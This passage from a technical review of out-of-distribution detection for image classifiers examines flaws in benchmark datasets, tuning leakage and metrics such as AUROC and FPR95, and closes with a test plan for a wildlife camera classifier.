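| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6 |
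| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1 |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an older ImageNet | 26.9 |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K classes | 20.2 |
| Textures, minus four patterns | Surface patterns | 20.0 |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | Plants | 2.5 |

Some of the labels overlap. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other images have a label that doesn't overlap but still show a known object. Photographs of table knives may include a plate, and images of stripes in Textures often show a zebra.

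### What known objects do to the results

Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposedly unknown images show known classes, and that a detector accepts a share $a$ of those. If it accepts a share $F$ of the truly unknown images, its measured FPR95 is

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,F$$

On Places, a perfect detector with $F = 0$ and $a = 0.95$ would get an FPR95 of 56.5%. Removing the known objects lowers the measured FPR95 by $c\,(a - F)$, so it falls most for detectors that best separate known objects from unknown ones.

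Bitterwolf and colleagues' results fit this. With a vision transformer, cleaning Places cut FPR95 by 19.6 points for the softmax score and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance. Cleaning Species cut it by 25.6 and 33.2 points. The gap between the two detectors widened, so the uncleaned sets had understated the Mahalanobis distance's lead, though this is a weaker result than a change in the detectors' order.

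One photograph shows a flying fox, an animal outside the training classes, with oranges behind it. The transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but the test counted this as a success because the confidence was low.

Their replacement is NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. For each candidate class, they first checked dictionaries and biological references to see whether any reading of an ImageNet label would include it. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though one of that label's keywords is the scientific name of only the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passed because it has no external ears, unlike the sea lion, which is an ImageNet class.

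They then inspected every image themselves and removed those that showed any part of a known object, those that didn't show the unknown object, and doubtful cases. Removing images like the one of the flying fox also avoids an argument over whether the main object or the background should decide the label.

The people who checked NINCO's images saw a vision transformer's five most likely labels for each image, to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This probably made them quicker to spot objects that the transformer recognises than objects it misses. Any objects from those classes that remain in NINCO are therefore likely to be ones that current models also miss.

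### A test built to fool one network

Besides containing known objects, ImageNet-O is biased against ResNet-50, because its creators looked for hard images by choosing ones that a ResNet-50 labeled confidently. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on it in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, and ResNet-50 came last.

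Selection alone can produce that result. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly accept 20% of a pool of unknown images, and their mistakes are independent. If a test keeps only the images that the first classifier accepts, the first has an error rate of 100% and the second still has 20%. Selecting images with the second classifier would reverse these rates. Real classifiers share many mistakes, so the second's error rate would be higher than 20%, and error rates would probably rise most for classifiers similar to the one used for selection.

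Choosing images by classifier confidence also raises the share that show known objects. If 10% of a pool shows known objects, and the classifier is confident about 80% of those images and 20% of the rest, known objects appear in 0.08/0.26, or 31%, of the selected images.

Galil and colleagues instead build a separate test for every combination of classifier and score:

1. Start with ImageNet-21K. Remove ImageNet's own classes, any class above or below them in the WordNet tree, and classes that usually appear with a known one, such as pool tables with pool balls.
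2. Take 200 images of each remaining class, 150 for measuring difficulty and 50 for the test.
3. Average the detection score over the 150 images. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
4. Sort the classes by this average, slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, and pick 11 positions from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).

With the softmax score, the classifiers did worse as the level rose and were close to chance at level 10. Most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so difficulty depends heavily on the classifier. A few classes were hard for nearly all of them. For example, every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly photographs "monarch", a known species that visibly lacks the viceroy's black line across the hindwing.

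Averaging over the levels would hide differences between them. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model, since rankings at neighbouring levels are very similar. But the rank correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.38, so the choice of levels matters.

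### Can classifiers be compared on different images?

The drawback of tailored tests is that two classifiers are no longer tested on the same images. Galil and colleagues argue that the classifiers can still be compared at the hardest level. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than B does on B's. Since A does worst on its own hardest classes, it must do at least as well on B's, so it also beats B there. A similar argument works for the easiest level.

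The argument holds only if level 10 contains the classes with the lowest AUROC, but the method sorts classes by average score, which can give a different order. Suppose all known images score between 0.75 and 0.95. An unknown class whose images all score 0.7 has an AUROC of 100%. Another unknown class, with half its images at 1.0 and half at 0.2, has an AUROC of 50%. The method still ranks the second class as easier because its average score is lower, at 0.6.

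That argument does not apply at the middle levels. Suppose there are three unknown classes, on which A has AUROCs of 60%, 80% and 90% and B has 75%, 70% and 99%. A has the higher median, 80% against 75%, but B is better on two of the three classes and on average. A particular camera will supply the same pictures whichever classifier is chosen, so a common test set is more useful for choosing between them. Tailored levels are better for finding one classifier's weak points.

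The pool also contains known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found them in 38.2% of the COOD images, which come from this benchmark. A good classifier gives such images high scores, which pushes their classes towards level 10. Some of the near-chance performance at that level may therefore come from classifiers correctly recognising known objects.

### Grading images by how much has changed

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) doubt that a sharp line separates known from unknown images. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which grains are removed one at a time from a heap of sand and nobody can say which removal stops it from being a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, separately measures how far each image is from the training set in meaning and in appearance.

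Long and colleagues use triples of short texts to learn a rotation of CLIP's shared feature space for text and images. For example, a triple could be "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a car". Training brings the first half of the rotated features closer together for the two dog texts, and the second half closer together for the two photo texts. The same rotation then splits an image's features into a meaning half and an appearance half.

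For each half, the size of the shift is the cosine distance from the test image to its tenth-nearest ImageNet image. Long and colleagues divide each distance into eight levels and sort about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into the resulting 64 groups.

The split works fairly well. CLIP classifies 70.1% of ImageNet images correctly with all its features, 67.5% with the meaning half and 7.3% with the appearance half. Chance accuracy is 0.1%, so the appearance half still contains some information about the object.

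ImageNet-21K has few unusual styles, so images were also generated in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each step up a scale. All detectors use a ResNet-50.

| Detector | Meaning, real images | Appearance, real images | Meaning, generated | Appearance, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
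| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On real images, most detectors gain nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest and largest shifts in meaning. A larger change in appearance makes detection slightly worse, which Long and colleagues attribute to the network extracting the object's features less well. Some groups of images are nearly empty, because images with a very different style rarely have a very familiar meaning. The missing images should be the hardest to detect, so their absence would tend to raise AUROC at large appearance shifts. Since AUROC falls there instead, the drop is probably real.

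On the generated images, the Mahalanobis distance changes about as much with style as with meaning. This supports the earlier finding that feature-based detectors flag cartoons and sketches of known objects as out-of-distribution.

Even with a graded scale, benchmark designers have to decide which images a detector should reject. "African bush elephant" is technically a different label from ImageNet's "African elephant", but it is reasonable for a detector to accept an image of one. An AUROC near 50% at the bottom of the scale can therefore be correct, and the curve alone can't show where on the scale such a score becomes a failure.

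The grades also depend on CLIP, so they would be a questionable basis for testing a detector that itself uses CLIP. Another problem is that Long and colleagues count backgrounds as part of an image's meaning, because ImageNet-21K has classes such as "beach" and "snow". A tractor in a cow pasture may therefore get a smaller meaning shift than a tractor on a road. If a detector accepts the tractor in the pasture because of the grass, the benchmark will make the error look like ordinary confusion between similar classes.

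### Which shifts can a classifier detect?

The same group tried to work out which images a classifier could detect at all, based on its training classes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, start with known classes that are Gaussian clouds of equal shape around means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$. The semantic difference space contains every direction in which the means differ:

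$$\mathcal{S} = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, training with weight decay shrinks a linear classifier's weights to zero in all directions perpendicular to $\mathcal{S}$. Those directions don't help separate the classes, and weight decay penalises any weight on them. Two groups of images whose means differ only in those directions therefore get the same distribution of outputs.

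For example, let cats have mean $(-1, 0)$ and dogs $(1, 0)$, so that $\mathcal{S}$ is the first axis. An unknown class at $(1, 5)$ gets the same outputs as dogs, so no score computed from the outputs can separate the two. An unknown class at $(0, 0)$ gets less confident outputs and is easier to detect. But a class at $(4, 0)$ also differs from dogs within $\mathcal{S}$, and the classifier is even more confident that it is a dog. Detection from outputs therefore requires a difference within $\mathcal{S}$, but such a difference isn't always enough.

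The result doesn't cover scores computed from features. As in the earlier example with boats, the Mahalanobis distance can still detect a class like the one at $(1, 5)$.

The choice of training labels can greatly affect how well a detector recognizes new classes. Long and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds and held out 26 others. The first network was trained with the 100 breeds as separate classes, and the second with all of them in a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. The softmax score's AUROC for detecting the 26 new breeds was 74.0% with the first network and 51.4% with the second. Ten post-hoc and five training-based methods all stayed between 50% and 53% with the second network.

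The theory is harder to apply to changes in style. A network trained to recognise objects should ignore style, but its softmax score detected quick line drawings with an AUROC of 80.4% and clip art with 53.0%. The network classified only 14.5% of the drawings correctly, compared with 61.7% of the clip art. Long and colleagues infer that the drawings differ more within the network's semantic difference space. They may be right, but a space inferred from the results is less useful for predicting them.

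### The separability probe

Long and colleagues assess existing benchmarks with their OOD Separability Probe, a linear classifier much like Li and colleagues' oracle. They train it on a network's features for half of an OOD test set and an equal number of ImageNet images. Its AUROC on other images measures how separable the two sets are.

The next table compares the AUROC, in per cent, of the probe and the best of ten post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50. The second column lists the shares of known objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. NINCO was built to exclude known objects, and the last three sets contain only known classes.

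| Test set | Known objects (%) | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| NINCO | 0 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 20–26 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 100 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 100 | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 100 | 88.5 | 96.4 |

Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures too easy for comparing strong detectors, but still useful as a basic check. They advise caution with sets that have a low probe score, such as ImageNet-V2. They recommend SSB-hard for further research because its probe score is far higher than any detector's score.

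But the known objects in SSB-hard change what that gap means. If a share $c$ of the test set shows known objects, an overall AUROC of $A$ requires an AUROC on those objects of at least

$$\frac{A - (1 - c)}{c}$$

even if the detector ranks every truly unknown image correctly. For the probe on SSB-hard this is 0.384/0.416, or about 92%. The probe therefore separates known objects in SSB-hard from known objects in ImageNet, which a detector of new classes has no reason to do. It can do so because it has trained on other images from the same test set. A detector that scored known objects alike in both sets could reach only about 79%, and the best one already has 77.2%.

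The formula also raises doubts about the near-perfect results on Textures. To reach its AUROC of 97.5%, the best detector must rank a known object from Textures below an ordinary ImageNet photograph in nearly nine out of ten pairs. Most of these objects are probably close-ups, which look unusual, but the detector still gets a higher score for rejecting them.

### Should "undetectable" images stay in?

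An image can have a low probe score because it shows a known class, as in ImageNet-V2. A detector should accept such an image, so it doesn't belong on the OOD side of the benchmark. The same is true of a new dog breed when the classifier labels every breed "dog", and Long and colleagues are right that counting it as OOD would be inappropriate.

A low score can also mean that the network produces similar features for an unknown object and a known one, as the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks did for dogs and cats. Leaving out dogs for this reason would hide a failure that users need to know about. It would also repeat ImageNet-O's mistake of choosing images based on one network, but in the opposite direction.

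NINCO has several such cases. The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. It accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often label "sea lion". But a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the same images correctly. The images belong in the test because they contain enough information to recognize a fur seal.

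Very easy images can also be worth keeping. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 tests, each a set of simple artificial images, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the set. For one modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the softmax score rejected them all. The Mahalanobis distance failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Blocked or broken cameras produce such images, so a detector should have to pass these tests even though they are useless for ranking good detectors.

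### Choosing test images for a classifier of dog breeds

Suppose a kennel club has a classifier for 100 breeds and wants it to reject everything else. It first has to decide what each label covers. A puppy of a known breed should count as known, for instance, but the club may want to reject a cross between two known breeds. With that settled, it can collect these groups:

| Images | Correct answer | What to check |
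|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the 100 breeds | Accept | The breed label is right |
| 26 other breeds | Reject | No known breed is also in the picture |
| Wolves and foxes | Reject | The animal isn't a dog that resembles one |
| Cats, furniture and vehicles | Reject | No known breed is in the background |
| Kennels, leads and dog beds | Reject | No dog is visible |
| Black, white and grey frames | Reject | Nothing |

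The 26 other breeds are the most important group. If they come from ImageNet, like the known breeds, a detector has few differences in source to exploit. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each, or 1,300 in all, few enough to inspect by hand. The empty kennels and leads test whether the detector accepts familiar surroundings without a dog.

The club should be careful with labels from the larger ImageNet-21K. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any breed in the WordNet tree, so an automatic filter would keep it, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that its images mostly show German shepherds. If the German shepherd is one of the 100 breeds, most of those images show a known breed.

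The classifiers and detectors being compared should not help choose the images. If a new breed looks almost identical to a known one, the club can ask a judge who knows both. If the judge can tell them apart from the photograph, it should stay in the benchmark, even if the detectors do badly on it. If the breeds differ only in pedigree, the club should leave the photograph out, because the difference isn't visible in it.

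The club also has to choose how many images to take from each group, because the mix can determine the result. With Long and colleagues' breed classifier, the energy score had an AUROC of 97.8% on objects other than dogs and 76.2% on new breeds. If a test had nine images of other objects for every image of a new breed, the overall AUROC would be about 95.6%, and the club might not notice that its detector often mistakes new breeds for known ones.

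## How should detectors be tuned, graded and compared?

A carefully chosen test set can still give misleading results if developers also use it to tune their detector. Many detectors have settings to choose, such as ODIN's temperature and the size of the change it makes to each image. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues list ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector among the methods whose developers chose settings using the test images, including the unknown ones. Users can't do this because they don't have the unknown images until the detector is in use.

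### Tuning on one set of outliers and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets instead of two:

1. Train a model on the known images.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings using held-out known images and one set of unknown images.
3. Measure accuracy on new known images and a second set of unknown images, which played no part in the first two steps.
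4. Repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

Known and unknown images count equally, so random guessing gives 50%.

An ordinary network trained to tell the known images from the first set of unknown ones was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third was 68%. Across 308 combinations of three datasets, the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the first set of outliers lost the most accuracy on the third dataset. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, though its average accuracy stayed below 80%. Comparing an image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image worked better than setting a threshold on the softmax.

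Some of that loss may come from the threshold rather than from what the detector learned. Suppose known images score between 0.8 and 1, handwritten digits score below 0.2, and photographs of new animals score between 0.6 and 0.7. AUROC is 100% for both unknown groups. But someone who tunes on the digits might set the threshold at 0.5, and the detector would then accept every new animal as known. Its accuracy on an equal mix of known images and new animals would be 50%.

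The scheme also does not remove low-level cues. If all three datasets come from different sources, a detector that rejects any unfamiliar source will pass.

### OpenOOD's protocol and its rankings

OpenOOD v1.5 uses outliers from separate classes for training, tuning and testing. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning and removed those classes from the test set. The software tries each listed setting and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images. This search is off by default, according to the OpenOOD code page (2022), so a careless researcher could compare a tuned new method with untuned old ones.

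The separation is weaker than in the three-dataset scheme, because the tuning images share a source with some of the test images. The tuning images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of its near-OOD test sets, and those for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of its far-OOD test sets. The shared source probably matters little for a score with one or two settings, but it could matter for a detector that learns from the outliers.

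Zhang and colleagues found that no method performs best in every test. The table shows AUROC in per cent for a few of the roughly 40 methods they compared. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, while the ImageNet results come from a single ResNet-50 per method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
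| Temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH has the best far-OOD result on ImageNet and one of the worst on CIFAR-10. Of the post-hoc methods, only temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, beats the plain softmax in both groups of all four standard benchmarks. Its lead ranges from 0.06 to 2.3 points, and the smallest are well within the variation between runs.

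The network affects the ranking too. ASH and ReAct, the two strongest scores on the ResNet-50, got much worse on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did better there. How the ResNet-50 was trained can also matter more than the choice of score. On near-OOD classes, switching from softmax to ASH gained 2.2 points, and training the classifier with AugMix gained another 4.0.

OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers four standard and two full-spectrum benchmarks. The only news item on its page is its June 2023 launch, and a ranking from 2023 is a poor guide to the best method today. Researchers still use the benchmark, including Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*.

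A more recent comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers, using 655 unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were best on six of the eight classifiers. On most of these six, the winning variant first scales the features to length 1, a step missing from the plain Mahalanobis score that did so badly in OpenOOD.

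The choice of network again mattered more than the choice among good detectors. With the best detector for each network, FPR95 ranged from 80.2% for a ResNet-50 to 64.4% for a large DINOv3 model. On those two networks, the best detector led the second-best by only 2 to 3 points. With 655 images, the standard error of a single FPR95 is about 2 points, so leads this small may be due to chance. Picking the best of 21 detectors on the test images is also mild leakage, so the 64.4% is slightly optimistic.

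### What averages hide

An average over several test sets can hide a failure on one of them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives an example with ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet images, 11.4% of the LSUN scenes and 50.9% of the house numbers. The average is 22%, less than half the rate for house numbers.

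They then chose a threshold using CIFAR-100 as the tuning set. The share of house numbers accepted fell to 17.0%, but the detector now rejected 19.6% of the known images. Many papers avoid this dilemma by letting the threshold differ between test sets. This happens automatically with the version of FPR95 that counts unknown inputs as positive, since its threshold depends on the unknown images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that tests should use a single threshold for all inputs because users have to.

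Ranking detectors by average score has the same weakness. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the second-best average FPR95 on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, but its method is outside the top four on two of the six test sets. A different detector would be a better choice for images like those in these two sets.

### Searching for the worst outliers

Results for a single test set are also averages. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, instead looked for the images that a detector most confidently mistakes for known ones. They defined families of images $g(z)$, each controlled by a small set of numbers $z$. In one family, five numbers move, rotate, scale and shear a test image, and in another, four numbers change its colours. In a third, 64 numbers control an image generator trained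 on the unknown dataset.

They then search each family by random steps. With $S$ as the detection score, the search draws samples from

$$p(z) \propto e^{S(g(z))/T}$$

At each step, the search proposes a small change to $z$. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and it accepts one that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. With $T = 1$, it has a 37% chance of accepting a drop of 1. Accepting some drops helps it escape local maxima. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the highest-scoring image it has visited.

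The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes. CSI learns partly by comparing altered copies of each image, and SNGP is trained to preserve distances between images in its features.

| Detector | House numbers, original | Moved or rotated | Recoloured | Generated | Portraits, original | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 48.4 |
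| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 | 99.2 | 73.6 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 76.1 | 89.2 | 48.8 | 88.2 | 14.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

All four detectors look equally good on the original house numbers, but the search revealed that the Mahalanobis detector accepts pink and cyan images, whatever they show. Leakage also inflates its 99.3% score, because Yoon and colleagues tuned some of its settings on other images from the same unknown dataset. Another detector, SSD, consistently accepted portraits of blonde white women. Similar detectors often missed the same kinds of images, but CSI and outlier exposure each detected the images the other missed.

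These figures don't measure how often a detector will fail in use. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one variation in 1,000. Even 2,000 random tries would find one about 86% of the time, so the worst-case AUROC could be very low even though failures are rare. A search can also miss the worst image. As *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) explains, an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, and a lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee. The method is better suited to finding failures that a fixed test set doesn't contain than to ranking detectors.

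### Reporting spurious inputs with a control

Evaluators should report a separate result for each group of unknown inputs. For spurious inputs, they should report results at several correlation strengths, including zero as a control. On Waterbirds, FPR95 was already about 60% at zero correlation.

Failures in the control have causes other than the correlation, such as a familiar source of images or weak features. The increase in failure rate from the control to the 90% version estimates the effect of the correlation, as long as both versions have the same number of training images and the same class balance.

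The known test images must also stay the same. If their mix of backgrounds changes along with the training set, that change alone may move the 95% threshold.

With four training runs per version, the Waterbirds experiment had a standard error of about 9 points on the difference between two versions. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 18 runs per version would reduce it to about 4 points. That many runs is practical for a small network and could distinguish a rise of 15 points from chance.

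### What AUROC leaves out

Let $C(a)$ be the share of unknown inputs that a detector catches when it rejects a share $a$ of the known ones. AUROC is the average of $C(a)$ over all values of $a$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 C(a)\,da$$

A user who can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of known inputs cares only about values of $a$ up to 0.05. The other 95% of the range being averaged comes from thresholds this user would never choose.

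For example, suppose detector A gives 60% of unknown inputs lower scores than any known input, and the other 40% have the same distribution of scores as known inputs. Its AUROC is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 80%. Detector B gives its lowest scores to a tenth of the known inputs, the next lowest to all the unknown inputs, and the highest to the rest of the known inputs. Its AUROC is 90%. When both are set to raise false alarms on 5% of known inputs, A catches 62% of the unknown inputs and B catches none.

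*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two goals closer to practice. One is to catch as many unknown inputs as possible within a fixed rate of false alarms, and the other is to minimise the total loss from both kinds of error. The ideal score, the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ with its sign reversed here, achieves both goals and the highest AUROC. The three criteria can therefore differ only in how they rank imperfect detectors, which include all real ones.

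In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, AUROC and a measure at a single threshold selected the same detector for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. The benchmark also measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm, and the three measures often gave different results for the harder anomalies.

### When unknown inputs are rare

FPR95 doesn't depend on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unknown, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%. The threshold rejects 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, which is 495 false alarms. It also rejects 80 of the 100 unknown inputs. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are therefore correct.

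If half the inputs were unknown, as in many benchmarks, 94% of the alarms would be right. For a share $\pi$ of unknown inputs and an FPR95 of $F$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

Lowering FPR95 barely helps here. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 595 alarms, of which only 100, or 17%, would be right. The other 495 would be false alarms, because the 95% threshold rejects 5% of known inputs. To catch 80 unknown inputs and have half its alarms be right, the detector could raise only 80 false alarms, so it would have to accept 99.2% of known inputs. FPR95 doesn't measure how many unknown inputs the detector would catch at that threshold.

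The detector in the example may still be worth using. Of the 9,425 inputs it accepts, 20 are unknown, so it lowers the share of unknown inputs from 1% to 0.2%. Whether this justifies 495 false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold raises 99 false alarms but misses 50 unknown inputs instead of 20. That is 396 fewer false alarms and 30 more misses, so the stricter threshold is better if one miss does less harm than about 13 false alarms.

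### Other metrics

A common alternative is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is essentially the average precision that Ahmed and Courville used. *What Information Matters?* (2026), which deals with graph data, recommends AUPR when unknown inputs are rare, because AUROC can look too optimistic in that case. But AUPR depends on the mix of inputs in the test. Random guessing scores about 72% when the test contains 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers as the unknown inputs, but would score 1% in the system above. AUPR is therefore informative only if the test has the share of unknown inputs that the user expects, or reweights its images to match that share.

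Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a different metric, AUTC, for detectors whose scores lie between 0 and 1, with higher scores for unknown inputs. For each threshold, they compute the share of known inputs rejected and the share of unknown inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves, and lower is better. The first area equals the mean score of known inputs, $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second equals 1 minus the mean score of unknown inputs, $m_{\text{out}}$, so

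$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

AUTC is lower, and therefore better, when the average scores of known and unknown inputs are further apart. A wide gap makes it easier to pick a workable threshold, but stretching the scores also widens the gap. If all known inputs score 0.4 and all unknown ones 0.6, AUTC is 0.4. Moving the scores to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers it to 0.1, although the detector separates the inputs perfectly in both cases. This sensitivity, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, makes AUTC a doubtful way to compare different kinds of score.

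Two other approaches also count the classifier's mistakes. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to let through a fixed share of unknown images, then report the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. If 700 of 1,000 known images pass and the classifier gets 650 of those right, the result is 65%. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) includes OOD detection in a broader benchmark of classifier failures. It uses the same AUROC formula but labels different cases as ones the detector should catch.

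For a particular user, the best measures are probably simple counts of false alarms and misses per 10,000 inputs, at one threshold and at the expected share of unknown inputs. A researcher who doesn't know the user can publish the whole curve $C(a)$ for each group, so that anyone can compute these counts from it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two detectors are comparable only if they have the same resources. Five things often differ between papers:

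- **The network.** ASH's collapse on transformers shows that a score can be good for one architecture and bad for another. A comparison should use the same trained weights, or several networks for every score.
- **The pretraining data.** A network that has already trained on the "unknown" objects has an advantage over one that hasn't.
- **The score.** A new training method needs the same score as its rivals, since much of ET-OOD's apparent gain came from changing the score.
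- **The auxiliary images.** Zhang and colleagues found that training with outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble them.
- **Access to a batch.** A method that sees hundreds of test images at once should compete with others that do, at the same batch size and the same share of unknown images.

A comparison can include a method that needs an extra resource, but any gain is then due to the method and the resource together.

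### A test plan for one classifier

Suppose a nature reserve uses a classifier for 20 kinds of animal on photographs from automatic cameras. In the training photographs, most deer stand in meadows and most boar in woods. About 1% of new photographs show something other than these 20 kinds, and the rangers can check 200 alarms per 10,000 photographs. The last column shows which ideas are published and which are our own synthesis, which no cited paper has tested as a whole.

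| Step | Fault it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide which photographs to reject: new species and empty scenes, but not a known animal at night. | Treating changed appearance as a new class | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2. Tune on some unknown species and test on others, from different cameras. | Tuning leakage | Shafaei and colleagues; separate cameras are our synthesis |
| 3. Give every detector the same network, extra images, batch size and number of settings to try. | Crediting a score with the effect of its resources | Our synthesis |
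| 4. Set one threshold that accepts 99% of known validation photographs. | A different threshold for each unknown group | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues; the 99% is our synthesis |
| 5. Train with 50%, 70% and 90% of deer and boar in their usual habitat, 18 times each, and keep the test photographs fixed. | Blaming the correlation for other failures | Ming and colleagues; the fixed test set and 18 runs are our synthesis |
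| 6. Resize the same test photographs in several ways. | Reacting to low-level cues | Anirudh and Thiagarajan |
| 7. Report misses for each unknown group, and false alarms by habitat and time of day. | Failures hidden by averages | Our synthesis |
| 8. Convert the results to alarms per 10,000 photographs with 1% unknown. | Ignoring how rare unknown inputs are | Our synthesis |
| 9. After choosing a detector, search for altered images that fool it. | Blind spots in the fixed test set | Yoon and colleagues; the timing is our synthesis |

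The 99% threshold is chosen to fit the rangers' capacity. It produces 99 false alarms per 10,000 photographs, so even if the detector also catches all 100 unknown inputs, the total stays just within the limit. With 2,000 known validation photographs, only 20 fall below the threshold, so the true false alarm rate could easily be between 0.6% and 1.4%. Cameras often take several nearly identical pictures of one animal, which increases the uncertainty unless the reserve keeps only one picture per visit.

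The results of step 5 also suggest what to fix. If the detector accepts 60% of empty meadows at every correlation strength, breaking the link between deer and meadows probably won't help, and the reserve should try a network with better features. If the share accepted rises from 20% in the control to 60% in the 90% version, it is sensible to start by reweighting the training photographs or collecting more photographs of deer in woods.
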